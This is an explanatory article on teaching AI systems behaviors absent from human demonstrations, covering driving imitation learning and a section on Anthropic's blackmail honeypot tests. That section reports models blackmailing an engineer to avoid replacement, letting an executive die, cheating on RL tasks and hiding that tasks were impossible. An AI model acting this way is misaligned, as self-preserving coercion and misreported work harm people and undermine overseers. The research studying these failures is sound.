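# Teaching AI systems behaviors that almost no human demonstration contains

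## Why human demonstrations leave out needed behavior

Imitation learning trains a model to reproduce what people did in recorded situations. Engineers have used it to make computers steer cars since the late 1980s, and the language models behind today's chatbots learn in much the same way, by predicting text that people wrote. A model trained this way cannot copy behavior that people never performed or never recorded. Skilled drivers seldom skid, so recordings of their driving contain hardly any recoveries from a skid. No person has ever been told that a newer version of themselves will take over tomorrow, so no text records how a person handled that news well. Developers want cars that recover from skids and AI agents that accept their own replacement, so they have to teach these behaviors by methods other than plain copying, most of which involve inventing examples.

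### Learning by copying

A demonstration is a recorded example of a situation and what an expert did in it. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) treats Dean Pomerleau's early driving experiments as the founding case. Pomerleau drove a car, recorded coarse camera images paired with steering angles, and trained a small neural network to predict the angle from the image. The trained network is a policy, a rule that turns situations into actions. Researchers call this kind of training behavior cloning, and *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026) describes it as the basis of modern large-scale robot control.

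With a chatbot, the situation is the conversation so far and the action is the next word or piece of a word. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) treats text generation as imitation learning in this sense. The copying happens in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train it further on chosen example inputs and outputs, such as questions paired with good written answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), by contrast, the model acts and training rewards the outcomes that score well. Nobody has to demonstrate the right action, but somebody has to decide what scores well. All three kinds of training can use synthetic data, meaning examples generated by a program or a model rather than recorded from the world.

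Developers can test the trained model in two ways. Open-loop testing scores single outputs on recorded situations. For example, the model receives a logged camera frame and proposes a path, but the next frame comes from the log regardless of that path. In closed-loop testing, the model's actions affect its next input. If it steers half a meter to the left, the next image shows the road from that position. One closed-loop run is called a rollout.

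### Four reasons a behavior is missing

Human demonstrations rarely show how to recover from mistakes, partly because experts seldom make any. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a program to play Super Mario Bros. by copying a near-perfect automatic player. That player always jumped while still well clear of an obstacle, so the copy had no examples of what to do when pressed against one and often got stuck there. They also trained a program to copy a human driver in a racing game, Super Tux Kart. Bagnell puts its failures at three or four per lap. More laps of human driving did not reduce the number of times it fell off the track, because the laps were nearly all alike and showed almost nothing about recovering from a mistake.

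Some situations are missing from demonstrations merely because they are rare. Drivers usually know to stop or turn around at a flooded street, but a fleet may record millions of frames without encountering one. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes a driving model trained on 30 million examples from about 60 days of driving, none of which contained a real collision. A situation can also be common in life but rare in a particular collection. *OPTED* (Da Col, Igl and colleagues, 2026) reports on a camera-based model called VaVAM, which learned to plan from two driving datasets. Fewer than 1% of the scenes in those datasets exceeded 50 km/h, compared with 22% in the paper's test. At highway speed, the model planned paths that were too slow for the moving car, and the steering software turned the implied braking into swerves off the road. VaVAM also received no reading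 of its own speed, so the missing examples were probably not the only cause. More recording does help with rare situations, but the rarer the situation, the more recording is needed.

Other behavior is common but missing from the finished text. People constantly correct themselves while they write, then delete the mistake before anyone else reads it. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) counted words that often mark a correction, such as "Wait" and "However", in widely used SFT datasets. In five ordinary datasets, the median example contained none. In two datasets written by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the medians were 30 and 170. Tsui then gave 14 models without reasoning training the same wrong answer either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. Accuracy was on average 64.5% lower when the mistake was in the model's own reply.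 Training one model further on 5,306 examples containing corrections cut the gap by 76%, and adding the word "Wait" after the mistake cut it by 89% without any training. The models evidently could correct themselves but had been trained on few examples of doing so. Tsui planted these errors, so the 64.5% is not an estimate of how often models miss their own mistakes in ordinary use. When errors that models had made themselves and failed to correct were presented as coming from outside, the models caught only 4 to 11% of them.

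Examples of people saying "I don't know" are also rare, because someone who can't answer a question on a web forum mostly writes nothing. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) counted how often models expressed doubt when writing about familiar topics and about unfamiliar or impossible ones. English models trained on web text hedged about 4% of the time in both cases. A model trained on Wikipedia, which rarely hedges, almost never did, and it described time machines as confidently as real events. The models' perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, was higher for the unfamiliar topics, but none of them hedged significantly more there. How often they hedged followed the conventions of their training text.

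Finally, some behavior has no human counterpart. For example, an AI agent may read in its working files that its operator will replace it next week. Human writing offers only loose parallels, such as employees who lose their jobs, people who face death, and much fiction about machines that resist being turned off. A model that imitates its sources may draw on any of these. Collecting more human writing would add similar parallels, and it is far from clear that a good response by a person under threat is a good response by software that its owner has every right to retire.

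A behavior can be missing from human demonstrations for more than one reason. Collisions, for example, are rare, and experts also avoid them. The reasons matter because they affect whether people could provide the missing demonstrations. A driving instructor could show how to get out of a skid, and a writer could leave corrections visible, but no human can demonstrate being an outdated language model.

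### How small errors grow

A model that copies demonstrations almost perfectly still needs recovery skills, because its few mistakes lead to situations where it copies less accurately. Bagnell describes a steering model that made only small errors, even on recorded frames left out of its training, but still drove off the road. A slight steering error moved the car off the center of the lane. The camera image then looked unlike most of the training images, which made the next error more likely and larger. This difference between the situations a model is trained on and those it encounters in use is called distribution shift. Here, the model's own actions cause the shift.

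*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows how much a policy's mistakes can compound over a task. Suppose the task has T steps and the loss at each step is at most 1, which means complete failure at that step. Let ε be the probability that the policy chooses differently from the expert, averaged over the situations the expert meets. If mistakes didn't affect later situations, the policy would make about Tε of them on average. But a mistake can lead to a situation the expert never met, and ε doesn't measure how the policy behaves there. In the worst case, it fails at every remaining step. Since the policy has about Tε chances to go astray and can lose up to T each time, its total loss can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε.

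For an error rate of 0.01 over 100 steps, Tε is 1 and T²ε is 100. The guarantee therefore allows a policy that agrees with the expert 99% of the time in states the expert visits to fail at all 100 steps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal version of the argument, in which the policy acts correctly until its first mistake and then fails at every later step. With the same numbers, it loses about 37 steps on average and completes the task without a mistake only 37% of the time. The table shows both calculations for this error rate.

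| Steps (T) | Mistakes if none affects later steps (Tε) | Steps lost if the first mistake ruins the rest | Worst-case bound (T²ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 10.9 | 25 |
| 100 | 1 | 37.2 | 100 |

The bound is a worst case, which some tasks reach and many do not. Much depends on whether a mistake can be undone. Ross and colleagues showed that if the policy errs at rate ε in the situations it reaches by itself, and one wrong action adds at most u to the cost when the expert takes over afterward, the total extra cost is at most uTε. When the expert can recover in a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows linearly with T. Foster and colleagues found that even plain copying can keep the growth linear. Their result requires an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, a policy that applies one rule at every step, a model able to represent the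 expert's rule, and training with the logarithmic loss, the usual measure of error in language models.

Steering errors can also grow faster than the formula suggests. The bound applies to discrete choices, where an action either matches the expert's or does not, but a steering angle can be wrong by any amount. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that with continuous actions, a simple imitator's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system where small disturbances die out on their own. They also proved that the problem largely disappears if the expert's demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations. Human demonstrations probably don't. Park and Levine assume they are very narrowly distributed, and the robot benchmark they built on that assumption reproduces several known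 failures of copying, though they are not convinced that accumulating error explains all of them.

Measurements on driving models fit the theory fairly well. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models on ordinary turns at junctions. The four with scores on NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark built from logged frames, planned 86 to 95% of its turns correctly under a strict rule. In closed-loop simulation, under a looser rule, the six completed 36% of the turns on average. For one model, the same kind of plan strayed more than a meter from the human path on 2 to 3% of frames when it started from the human driver's positions inside a junction, and on 12% when the model had driven itself there. Rotating the car four degrees at the entrance to a junction, in the direction each model was sensitive to, made three models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise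 completed. On straight road most models steered back after drifting, so errors there did not build up in the same way.

Copying human driving more closely can make a model drive worse. Da Col and colleagues trained a model called LTFv6 further with behavior cloning on recorded drives. The average distance between its planned path and the human one, measured three seconds ahead, fell from 4.34 meters to 0.60, but its closed-loop score also fell, from 26.5% to 12.8%. The same training raised the score of a second model, VaVAM, from 3.9% to 25.2%, partly because VaVAM adapted to the simulator's images. Of the three fine-tuning methods compared, cloning produced the closest match to human paths and the lowest driving score for both models.

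Open-loop tests can still be useful. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.90 between NAVSIM's combined score, which includes safety and progress, and closed-loop results on another benchmark. Open-loop and closed-loop tests also disagree for reasons other than compounding errors. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that open-loop scores often penalize a good maneuver because the human driver chose a different one, and that recorded traffic typically does not react to the car.

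Language models have a similar problem, since each word a model writes becomes part of the input for the next. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a table of words and numbers and asked them to keep a running sum, one word per turn. All but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. But when answering without written reasoning, even the best had less than a 50% chance of getting every turn right through turn 15. The researchers then inserted wrong answers into the earlier conversation. The more errors it contained, the worse the models did at turn 100, including the larger ones. Reasoning models were largely unaffected. This agrees with Tsui, who found little or no blind spot in reasoning models and credits this partly to training on text in which mistakes get corrected. Examples of recovery therefore seem to help a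 language model in roughly the way they would help a self-driving car.

Any method of filling these gaps needs a source for the missing examples and for the correct action in each. In DAgger, the method that Ross and colleagues proposed, the policy acts and an expert labels the situations it gets into, so the expert must be able to judge any situation. Such an expert exists for a racing game and could probably be found for a car in a skid. An AI agent reading about its own replacement has no expert to learn from, so its developers must decide what it should do before they can write any examples.

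## Finding the gap and settling the right behavior

When a model behaves badly in some situation, its training may never have covered that situation, or may have accidentally rewarded the bad behavior. New examples can fill a gap in coverage, but developers have to find and correct a faulty reward, or further training may undo what the examples teach. So they need to know which problem they have before they invent any examples.

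### Telling a gap from a faulty reward

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced a harmless habit to a faulty reward. From GPT-5.1 onward, its models mentioned goblins and gremlins increasingly often in metaphors. A "Nerdy" personality setting accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. OpenAI then compared RL outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the nerdy style scored the outputs with creature words higher. The habit also grew in responses without the Nerdy setting, where that reward never applied, so a faulty reward can cause unwanted behavior well outside the setting in which it is used.

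A behavior that training rewards should also become more common during training. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, with RL on coding tasks where cheating could earn the reward. They measured cheating on new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so the model could pass only by cheating. The rate rose from 3% before training to 38% after.

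If a gap in the training data causes the behavior, the behavior should be present before RL begins and should not become more common during it. Developers can also check directly whether the training data contains few of the situations in which the behavior appears. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4, a model from the AI company Anthropic, obeyed harmful instructions in the system prompt, the text that sets up a model's role before a user writes anything. Anthropic discovered that it had mistakenly left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It doubted that this was the sole cause, and fixing the problem took several kinds of changes.

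### The blackmail scenarios

The same model is better known for attempting blackmail in a test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published with the model in May 2025, describes a scenario in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company and could read the company's emails. The emails implied that a new AI system would soon replace it, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The system prompt told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. When it had other options, the model strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. Anthropic therefore designed the scenario so that the model could only accept replacement or blackmail the engineer. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of rollouts even when the emails said the new system was more capable and shared its values.

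Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic developed this into the agentic misalignment evaluation, a set of invented "honeypot" scenarios that give a model a tempting chance to misbehave while it acts by itself (the "agentic" part) with tools such as email. They ran it on 16 models from several developers. Nolan (2025) reports in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a more extreme scenario, most of the models were willing to cancel an emergency alert and let an executive die.

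These rates come from tests in which models had to choose between failure and harm, and the researchers noted that real work usually offers other options. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who said the exercise was meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people". The rates therefore do not estimate how often agents doing real work blackmail anyone. They do show that models from competing companies did not reliably accept being replaced. A mistake in one company's rewards is unlikely to explain that by itself, although the companies use similar training methods and could have made similar mistakes.

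### Why Claude chose blackmail

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations:

1. The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless was accidentally encouraging the behavior.
2. The behavior had carried over from other training, such as the training that builds capabilities.
3. Safety training had not covered such situations, so the model fell back on its pretraining prior, meaning what it had learned in pretraining to expect of an AI in a story like this one.

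They concluded that the gap in safety training was largely responsible.

Claude 4's safety training clearly had a gap, because nearly all of it was ordinary chat without tool use. In chat, the danger usually comes from a user who asks for something harmful, and the model has to decline. In the blackmail scenario, nobody asks for anything harmful. The model comes across a secret in its email and has to leave it alone. This doesn't prove that the gap caused the blackmail.

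To test the cause, Kutasov and colleagues changed the AI's name in another honeypot scenario, in which the AI could sabotage cancer research. They called it either Claude or another name chosen at random. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often under the other names. The researchers interpret this to mean that safety training had shaped a character called Claude, and that the model relied more on its pretraining when it played a different character. If training had rewarded the misbehavior, one would expect it to be at least as common under the name Claude. However, the rate was still quite high under that name, so playing its usual character was not enough to make the model behave well. The researchers do not report the same test for blackmail.

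The trend during training is evidence that a faulty safety reward did not cause the misalignment. In Anthropic's shorter account, *Teaching Claude why*, a smaller model went through a reduced version of post-training focused on alignment data. Its rate of agentic misalignment fell slightly and leveled off early. If the safety rewards had encouraged misalignment, the rate should have risen, as cheating did in the experiment by Khursheed and colleagues.

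Kutasov and colleagues also take this trend as evidence that the behavior did not carry over from other training. That inference is weaker, because a run focused on alignment data reveals little about the effects of capability training, and the goblin case showed that a rewarded habit can spread. When Anthropic reviewed Claude Opus 4's behavior during RL, it found episodes in which the model had cheated to score well. In others, the model was accidentally given an impossible task, recognized that it was impossible, and submitted a plausible-looking attempt without saying so. Nobody has shown that such episodes contributed to the blackmail, but the published experiments do not rule it out.

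A further experiment tested whether safety training had covered too narrow a range of settings. Kutasov and colleagues started from the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4 and trained it with RL on several mixtures of chat environments. In the plain environments, a user made a harmful request or tried to trick the model into complying, and the system prompt was short or absent. The altered versions kept the user's message but added tool definitions and longer, more varied system prompts. The model never needed the tools, and a human user was always present, so even the altered environments had little in common with the blackmail scenario. Still, the model improved faster on the honeypot scenarios when the training mixture included them. Since even these changes helped, what the model learned in plain chat was probably not carrying over fully to settings that looked different.

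The size of this effect is unclear. The researchers describe the reduction in misalignment as substantial in their introduction, but call the improvement "small but significant" in their results section. They also changed the tools and the system prompts together, so the result does not show which change mattered.

Kutasov and colleagues also reduced misbehavior with stories about well-behaved AIs and with better examples of good conduct. This shows that new material can change the behavior, but it is weaker evidence about the cause, because enough good examples might also overcome a tendency that came from a faulty reward.

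It is even less certain which part of pretraining the model fell back on. Anthropic blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The essay *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition* objects that the research offered as evidence is only vaguely related to that claim. Stories of humans who blackmail each other could have had the same effect, and so could the scenario's own plot, in which a secret affair and an approaching deadline strongly suggest blackmail.

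In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of text about AI by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, then asking them to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in various scenarios. On the main set of questions, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and a model trained without most of the text about AI did so 31% of the time. Adding invented documents about misbehaving AIs, as about 1% of the training text, raised the rate to 51%, while the same share of documents about well-behaved AIs lowered it to 9%. Text about AI evidently influences what models choose. However, the ordinary model's rate was close to the 50% expected from random guessing, and choosing between two written options is much easier than running a company's email. The extra stories about bad AIs also made no difference on questions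 for which the researchers had written no documents.

Developers could add examples of an AI agent under pressure without settling that dispute, because the safety training lacked them whichever texts the model fell back on. More training of the usual kind may not be enough. Khursheed and colleagues used synthetic documents, questions with model-written answers, and RL to teach gpt-oss-20b three versions of a constitution, a developer's written account of how its model should behave. On the agentic misalignment evaluation, two of the resulting models took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original model, and the third did so about as often.

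### Where the right answer comes from

Geometry can supply the right action for a car that has drifted within its lane. Suppose a program shifts a recorded car half a meter to the right and aims it at a point on the center line 20 meters away. If the target is a distance y to the side and a straight-line distance L away, the circular arc from the car's present heading to the target has a curvature of 2y/L². In this case the curvature is 2 × 0.5/20², or 0.0025 per meter, which gives a circle with a radius of 400 meters. A car with 2.8 meters between its axles would turn its front wheels about 0.4 degrees to the left to follow it. A computer can calculate this for millions of frames with very little computation, provided it knows where the car and the lane are. But the formula doesn't account for traffic, so if a cyclist is riding where the car should return, the model will learn the wrong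 action.

Developers could ask a human driver to steer toward the edge of an empty test track, then record the driver's return to the lane. This takes the driver's time and requires a track, and some situations are too dangerous to stage. The recording has to start after the deliberate drift, or the model will learn to drift as well. A driver who has planned the mistake may also recover more smoothly than someone taken by surprise.

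When developers can recognize a bad outcome but can't specify the right action, they can penalize that outcome in RL. Kutasov and colleagues did this with honeypot scenarios, with rewards for aligned behavior, and report effects similar to those of training on written examples. The model has to act many times and sometimes fail, so the failures must be harmless, which for cars usually means training in a simulator. The main danger is that the model avoids the penalty in a way nobody wanted, as when a car that loses points only for collisions gets a perfect score by never moving.

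Examples can also come from a teacher model that is given information the student model won't have. For their constitution training, Khursheed and colleagues showed gpt-oss-20b the constitution and asked it to consider the text while answering questions. They kept the answers that followed the constitution, removed the constitution from the prompts, and trained the model on the resulting examples, so it learned to answer as if the constitution were still in the prompt. The developer has to generate and filter many answers, and the extra information must be enough for the teacher to answer correctly.

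A student can wrongly learn to act as if it has knowledge that it lacks. Claude Opus 4's pretraining data included about 150,000 transcripts from an earlier experiment, without the system prompts that explained its fictional setting. Anthropic found that an early version of the model sometimes made up the missing context, including references to a fictional chicken company from the experiment. Deliberate teaching can have the same effect if the teacher's answers refer to instructions that the student never sees. In a driving simulator, a teacher that can see a pedestrian hidden behind a truck might brake. The student sees only the truck and may learn to brake for trucks.

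When developers have to decide the right behavior themselves, such as how an AI agent should respond to being replaced, they can write their decisions down as principles. For example, they have to decide whether an agent may plead for its own survival. When Kutasov and colleagues had Claude produce training examples, one of the instructions they gave it was to argue openly against rules it finds unjust but leave the final decision to humans. Under that principle, an agent could tell management that its replacement seems rushed, but it could not threaten an engineer. Anthropic's constitution is a much broader set of principles, which Claude has also used to revise its own draft answers.

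Principles take work because people have to write and defend them, and then a person or a model has to apply them to every example. A model that does this may misjudge the situations that the examples are meant to fix. Kutasov and colleagues tried selecting examples with a preference model, which scores responses during Claude's RL. This worked even worse than keeping the examples in which the AI had resisted the temptation. They believe the preference model, like Claude itself, was poor at recognizing good behavior in those situations.

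## Perturbing recorded driving to teach recovery

In 2018, Bansal and colleagues at the self-driving company Waymo taught ChauffeurNet to recover from drifting by shifting recorded cars off their path and calculating a way back. Their plain imitation model could follow lanes and obey stop signs, but it got stuck behind parked cars and could not return to its path after a deviation on a curve. Waymo's *Learning to Drive* explains that the company didn't want its expert drivers to climb curbs or nearly hit other cars to show a network how to recover. Later methods let the policy drive in a simulator and correct the mistakes it makes there. The evidence so far suggests that a policy learns more from its own mistakes than from invented ones, though both help.

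### How ChauffeurNet invents a drift

ChauffeurNet takes a top-down picture of the road as input instead of camera images. Other software detects the lanes and road users and draws them on this picture, which is 400 by 400 pixels, with each pixel covering 20 centimeters. The picture extends 64 meters ahead of the car and 40 meters to each side. Its layers show the map, the traffic lights, the speed limit, the planned route, the other road users as boxes, and the car's own positions over the past eight seconds. The model uses these layers to predict ten points on the car's path over the next two seconds, and a controller converts the points into steering, acceleration and braking.

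This kind of input makes invented situations easy to create. To show the scene from half a meter further left, a program only has to redraw some boxes and lines. A model that uses cameras would need a realistic image from a place where there was no camera.

The researchers make each perturbed example from a recorded stretch of driving with the present moment in the middle. They randomly shift the car's present position by up to half a meter along each axis and its heading by up to 60 degrees to either side. A program then fits a smooth path through the original start, the moved point and the original end. The model receives the drift only as input, because it lies in the past, and learns to output the return to the lane, which lies in the future.

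The researchers discard paths that bend too sharply for a car to follow. They also give each perturbed example a tenth of the weight of a real one, because the model might otherwise tend to drive in a perturbed way.

### Learning from paths that the model should not copy

Some of the fitted paths run into another car or off the road. Bansal and colleagues kept them because the recorded drives contained no collisions to learn from. Copying these paths would teach the model to crash, so the researchers added penalties for crashing.

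Let B(x, y) be the probability, according to the model, that its own car will cover pixel (x, y) at a given future moment. Let Obj(x, y) be 1 where another road user is at that moment and 0 elsewhere, and let Road(x, y) be 1 on the road and 0 off it. For a picture W pixels wide and H pixels high, with the sums running over all its pixels, the two penalties are:

collision loss = (1/WH) × Σ B(x, y) × Obj(x, y)

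on-road loss = (1/WH) × Σ B(x, y) × (1 − Road(x, y))

Suppose the model plans to pass a parked car so closely that its own car would overlap the parked one in a strip 4 meters long and 40 centimeters wide, which covers 40 pixels. If the model gives each of those pixels a probability of 0.9, the collision loss is 36/160,000, or 0.000225. Moving the planned path 40 centimeters away from the parked car reduces the loss to zero, so training pushes the plan in that direction. With real drives alone, this loss would stop having any effect early in training, because a model that copies safe drivers well hardly ever plans a collision.

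But when a perturbed example ends in a collision, the imitation losses reward the model for copying the path while the collision loss penalizes it. The researchers therefore used imitation dropout, setting the weight of all imitation losses to zero for a random half of the training examples and leaving only the "environment" losses. These include the two penalties above, a penalty for leaving the target path regardless of the car's speed, and penalties for mispredicting the road area and the movements of other road users.

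Bansal and colleagues also had to keep the model from relying on its record of the car's past motion. Human drivers slow down before they stop at a stop sign, so a model can learn to stop only when the car has already been slowing. When the model drives by itself, nobody slows the car beforehand, and the car runs the sign. This is a case of causal confusion, in which a model relies on a cue that merely accompanies the real reason for an action. They removed the past positions from half of the training examples, which forced the model to use other cues.

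### What each part contributed

To find out which parts mattered, the researchers trained five models, M0 to M4, and tested them in closed-loop simulation. All five handled stop signs, red lights and ordinary lanes well. They differed on three harder scenarios, each with 20 variations in speed or starting position. In one, the car started off-center and at an angle on the approach to a curve. In another, a parked car partly blocked a two-way street.

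| Model | Training | Recovered on the curve | Hit the parked car |
|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | Imitation with past-motion dropout | Never | About half the time |
| M1 | M0 plus perturbed examples | In the slower half of the runs | About half the time |
| M2 | M1 plus environment losses | In the slower half of the runs | About half the time |
| M3 | M2 with imitation losses at half weight | Always | About half the time |
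| M4 | M2 with imitation dropout | Always | 10% of the time |

Perturbed examples alone taught the model some recovery, but didn't help it get past the parked car. Only the model with imitation dropout usually got past it. Halving the imitation losses was much less effective, perhaps because the conflicting instructions remained in every example. With 20 runs per scenario, a 10% collision rate is two collisions, and the researchers note that in the fastest runs even a perfect driver might not have had time to steer around the car.

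M3 did better than M4 in the remaining scenario, where the car came up behind a slower one. In the two variations with the greatest difference in speed, M4 tried to pass too aggressively and grazed the left edge of the road.

In an open-loop test on 10,000 recorded examples of expert driving, M0's predicted points were closer to the human path than M4's, although M4 was by far the better driver. But in an open-loop test on perturbed examples, M0 had larger errors than M1. An open-loop test can therefore reveal a missing recovery skill if it includes situations that require recovery.

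Waymo also tested M4 in a Chrysler Pacifica minivan on its private test track, where it followed a curved lane and handled stop signs and turns. The researchers did not consider M4 fully competitive with conventional planning software. It could not make U-turns, and the researchers had left highways out of the training data because the model's view did not extend far enough ahead.

### Correcting the policy's own mistakes

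A random shift is a guess about how the policy will go wrong. With DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, developers find out by letting it drive. Ross and colleagues describe the procedure as a loop:

1. An expert performs the task, and the developers train a first policy on the recording.
2. The policy performs the task itself, and the developers record every situation it reaches.
3. The expert states the right action for each of those situations.
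4. The developers add these new examples to all the earlier ones and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 and finally keep the policy that does best in validation.

In the simplest version, the policy stays in control throughout step 2. If it steers a kart toward the edge of the track, the kart keeps going that way, and the collection gains a series of examples in which the kart is closer and closer to the edge and the right action is to steer away. A new policy trained on these examples will make different mistakes, so the loop has to run more than once.

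In Super Tux Kart, extra laps of human driving had not helped. Each round of DAgger added one lap, or about 1,000 examples, and the policy almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds and never fell off after 15.

Ross and colleagues also proved a guarantee, under some assumptions about the training loss and the amount of data. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to the task's length, at least one of the policies has a low error rate in the situations it reaches by itself, so the linear bound uTε, plus a constant, applies to it. For a task of 100 steps, an error rate of 0.01 and a u of 3, the bound is 3 steps plus the constant, compared with a worst case of 100 for plain copying.

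The early rounds can waste data. In Super Mario Bros., the first policies often got stuck against an obstacle, and the program recorded the same useless situation repeatedly. Letting the expert take some of the actions, a share that halved every round, freed Mario and produced more varied examples. The final policy traveled slightly farther per stage, 3,030 units instead of 2,980, out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300.

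### Finding a teacher for cars

DAgger requires letting a bad policy drive and having someone label thousands of the situations it gets into, and neither is practical with a real car in traffic. Recent work therefore uses simulators such as Nvidia's AlpaSim, which reconstructs recorded streets in 3D and renders the camera views wherever the policy takes the car. A teacher is still needed to label those situations.

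In *RoaD* (Garcia-Cobo, Igl and colleagues, 2025), a driving policy proposes several plans at each step, and the simulator carries out the one closest to what the human driver did in the original recording. If even that plan is too far off, a recovery mode blends it with the human path. The resulting drives stay close to the policy's own behavior but are better than what it would have done unaided, so the researchers use them as new demonstrations. This raised the policy's driving score by 41% and cut collisions by 54% in AlpaSim scenes it had not trained on.

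The policy's mistakes change as it learns, so fresh rollouts should be more useful than old ones. Garcia-Cobo and colleagues tested this on a model that simulates traffic. Collecting rollouts once, before the extra training began, improved realism only a little more than half as much as collecting them constantly. Both improvements were small, though, and collecting once takes much less computation.

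Yadav, Bohn and Meisen (2026), in *Rectify, Don't Regret*, drop the guidance altogether. They let a model that predicts a car's path follow its own predictions, and use the recorded human path as the target from wherever it ends up. When the model replanned every half second, this training reduced collisions by 17 to 35% on three datasets and departures from the road by 10 to 67%. The training made little difference when the model planned only once and never had to deal with the results, as one would expect if the benefit comes from learning to recover.

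Such training can go wrong if the procedure is allowed to adjust an earlier plan to make a later one easier. The model can then reduce its loss by steering into convenient situations instead of learning to get out of inconvenient ones. Models trained this way had the fewest collisions at the replanning rate used in training and did worse at other rates. Treating each new position as fixed solved the problem.

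Both methods still depend on the human recording, which becomes a worse guide the farther the car strays from it. OPTED, by Da Col and colleagues, replaces the recording with a teacher that can drive from any position. It first trains this teacher with RL in a simulator that contains only maps and boxes. Because nothing has to be rendered, the teacher can practice for billions of steps. It loses points for a collision, but the run continues, so it also learns to keep driving afterward.

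The camera-based student then drives in AlpaSim. For each situation the student reaches, a program places the teacher at the same spot in the simple simulator and lets it drive on for a few seconds. The teacher's path becomes the student's target. Each round adds 32 new drives, and the student trains on the latest 512.

Da Col and colleagues tested OPTED on two existing models in 441 scenes kept out of training. A scene scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays too far from the recorded route. Otherwise the score depends on progress, with full marks for covering 80% of the route. The table gives average scores in percent.

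| Further training | LTFv6 | VaVAM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5 | 3.9 |
| Behavior cloning on recorded drives | 12.8 | 25.2 |
| RoaD's recovery mode | 32.9 | 30.7 |
| OPTED | 41.8 | 37.1 |

The gains carried over to a private set of scenes run by the organizers of a driving competition, where LTFv6's score rose from 25.1 to 32.2 and VaVAM's from 6.7 to 35.8. The comparison with RoaD is not quite fair, because RoaD usually chooses among several plans and both models produce only one at a time. OPTED did not make LTFv6 better at avoiding other cars. The share of scenes with an at-fault collision rose from 10.2% to 23.4%. Da Col and colleagues explain that LTFv6 drove farther before failing, and that the distance between collisions stayed about the same. Most of LTFv6's improvement came from staying on the road.

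The teacher scored 64.8 in the same test, so the students lacked much of its skill. A stronger teacher would not necessarily help. In a simpler setting, Da Col and colleagues tried two teachers that remembered earlier moments, and both scored higher than their own teacher, which had no memory. But the students of the teachers with memory drove only 66% and 56% as far between infractions as their teachers did, compared with 90% for the student of the teacher without memory. A student that sees only the present situation can't imitate decisions that depend on the past.

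A teacher's labels can also be wrong in the situations where they matter most. *RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) studied a driving model called SimLingo. About 80% of its failures on one benchmark were collisions, yet near-collisions were much rarer in its training data than in its own driving. The usual automatic teacher responds to a predicted collision by braking hard along its planned path. When *RoG-DAgger* simulated this teacher's plans from the moments before a crash, a noticeable share still ended in a collision, sometimes because the car needed to swerve.

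They therefore had the teacher try paths shifted to the side, and at junctions also try different speeds, and keep only plans that avoided the collision in a short simulation. They also limited what the teacher could see to the student's field of view and changed when it took over control. With all these changes, SimLingo's success rate on unfamiliar scenarios rose from 55% to 63%, and its score on long routes rose from 22 to 45. The published results do not show how much of this improvement came from better labels.

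### A test on ordinary turns

In the LaWanle study of November 2026, Gao and colleagues compared training on the policy's own mistakes with training on injected mistakes. They collected 269 right-angle turns from three simulators that rebuild real streets (57 from AlpaSim, 113 from Odyssey and 99 from HUGSIM). A policy fails a turn if it leaves the road, causes a collision, misses the turn, stalls or never reaches the junction. Replays of the human drives passed 88 to 100% of the turns. The best of six leading models passed 68% in one simulator and 9% in another.

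The study gives several reasons why these failures had not shown up on NAVSIM, which scores four-second plans made from recorded positions. In about half of NAVSIM's turning examples, the car is already turning and the model only has to continue. The navigation command comes from the recorded future and reveals the direction in 97% of them. At the start of a turn, a model can plan to go straight and still score almost full marks, because the car rarely leaves the road within four seconds.

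The closed-loop failures came from small errors in the car's heading. A car that points 4 degrees off its course moves about 1.4 meters sideways over the next 20 meters. To test whether the models corrected such errors too little, the researchers rotated the plans in 71 failed turns by the car's heading error, typically a degree or two. The car then finished 36 turns cleanly. When they rotated the plans by the same amount in a random direction, it finished only 3.

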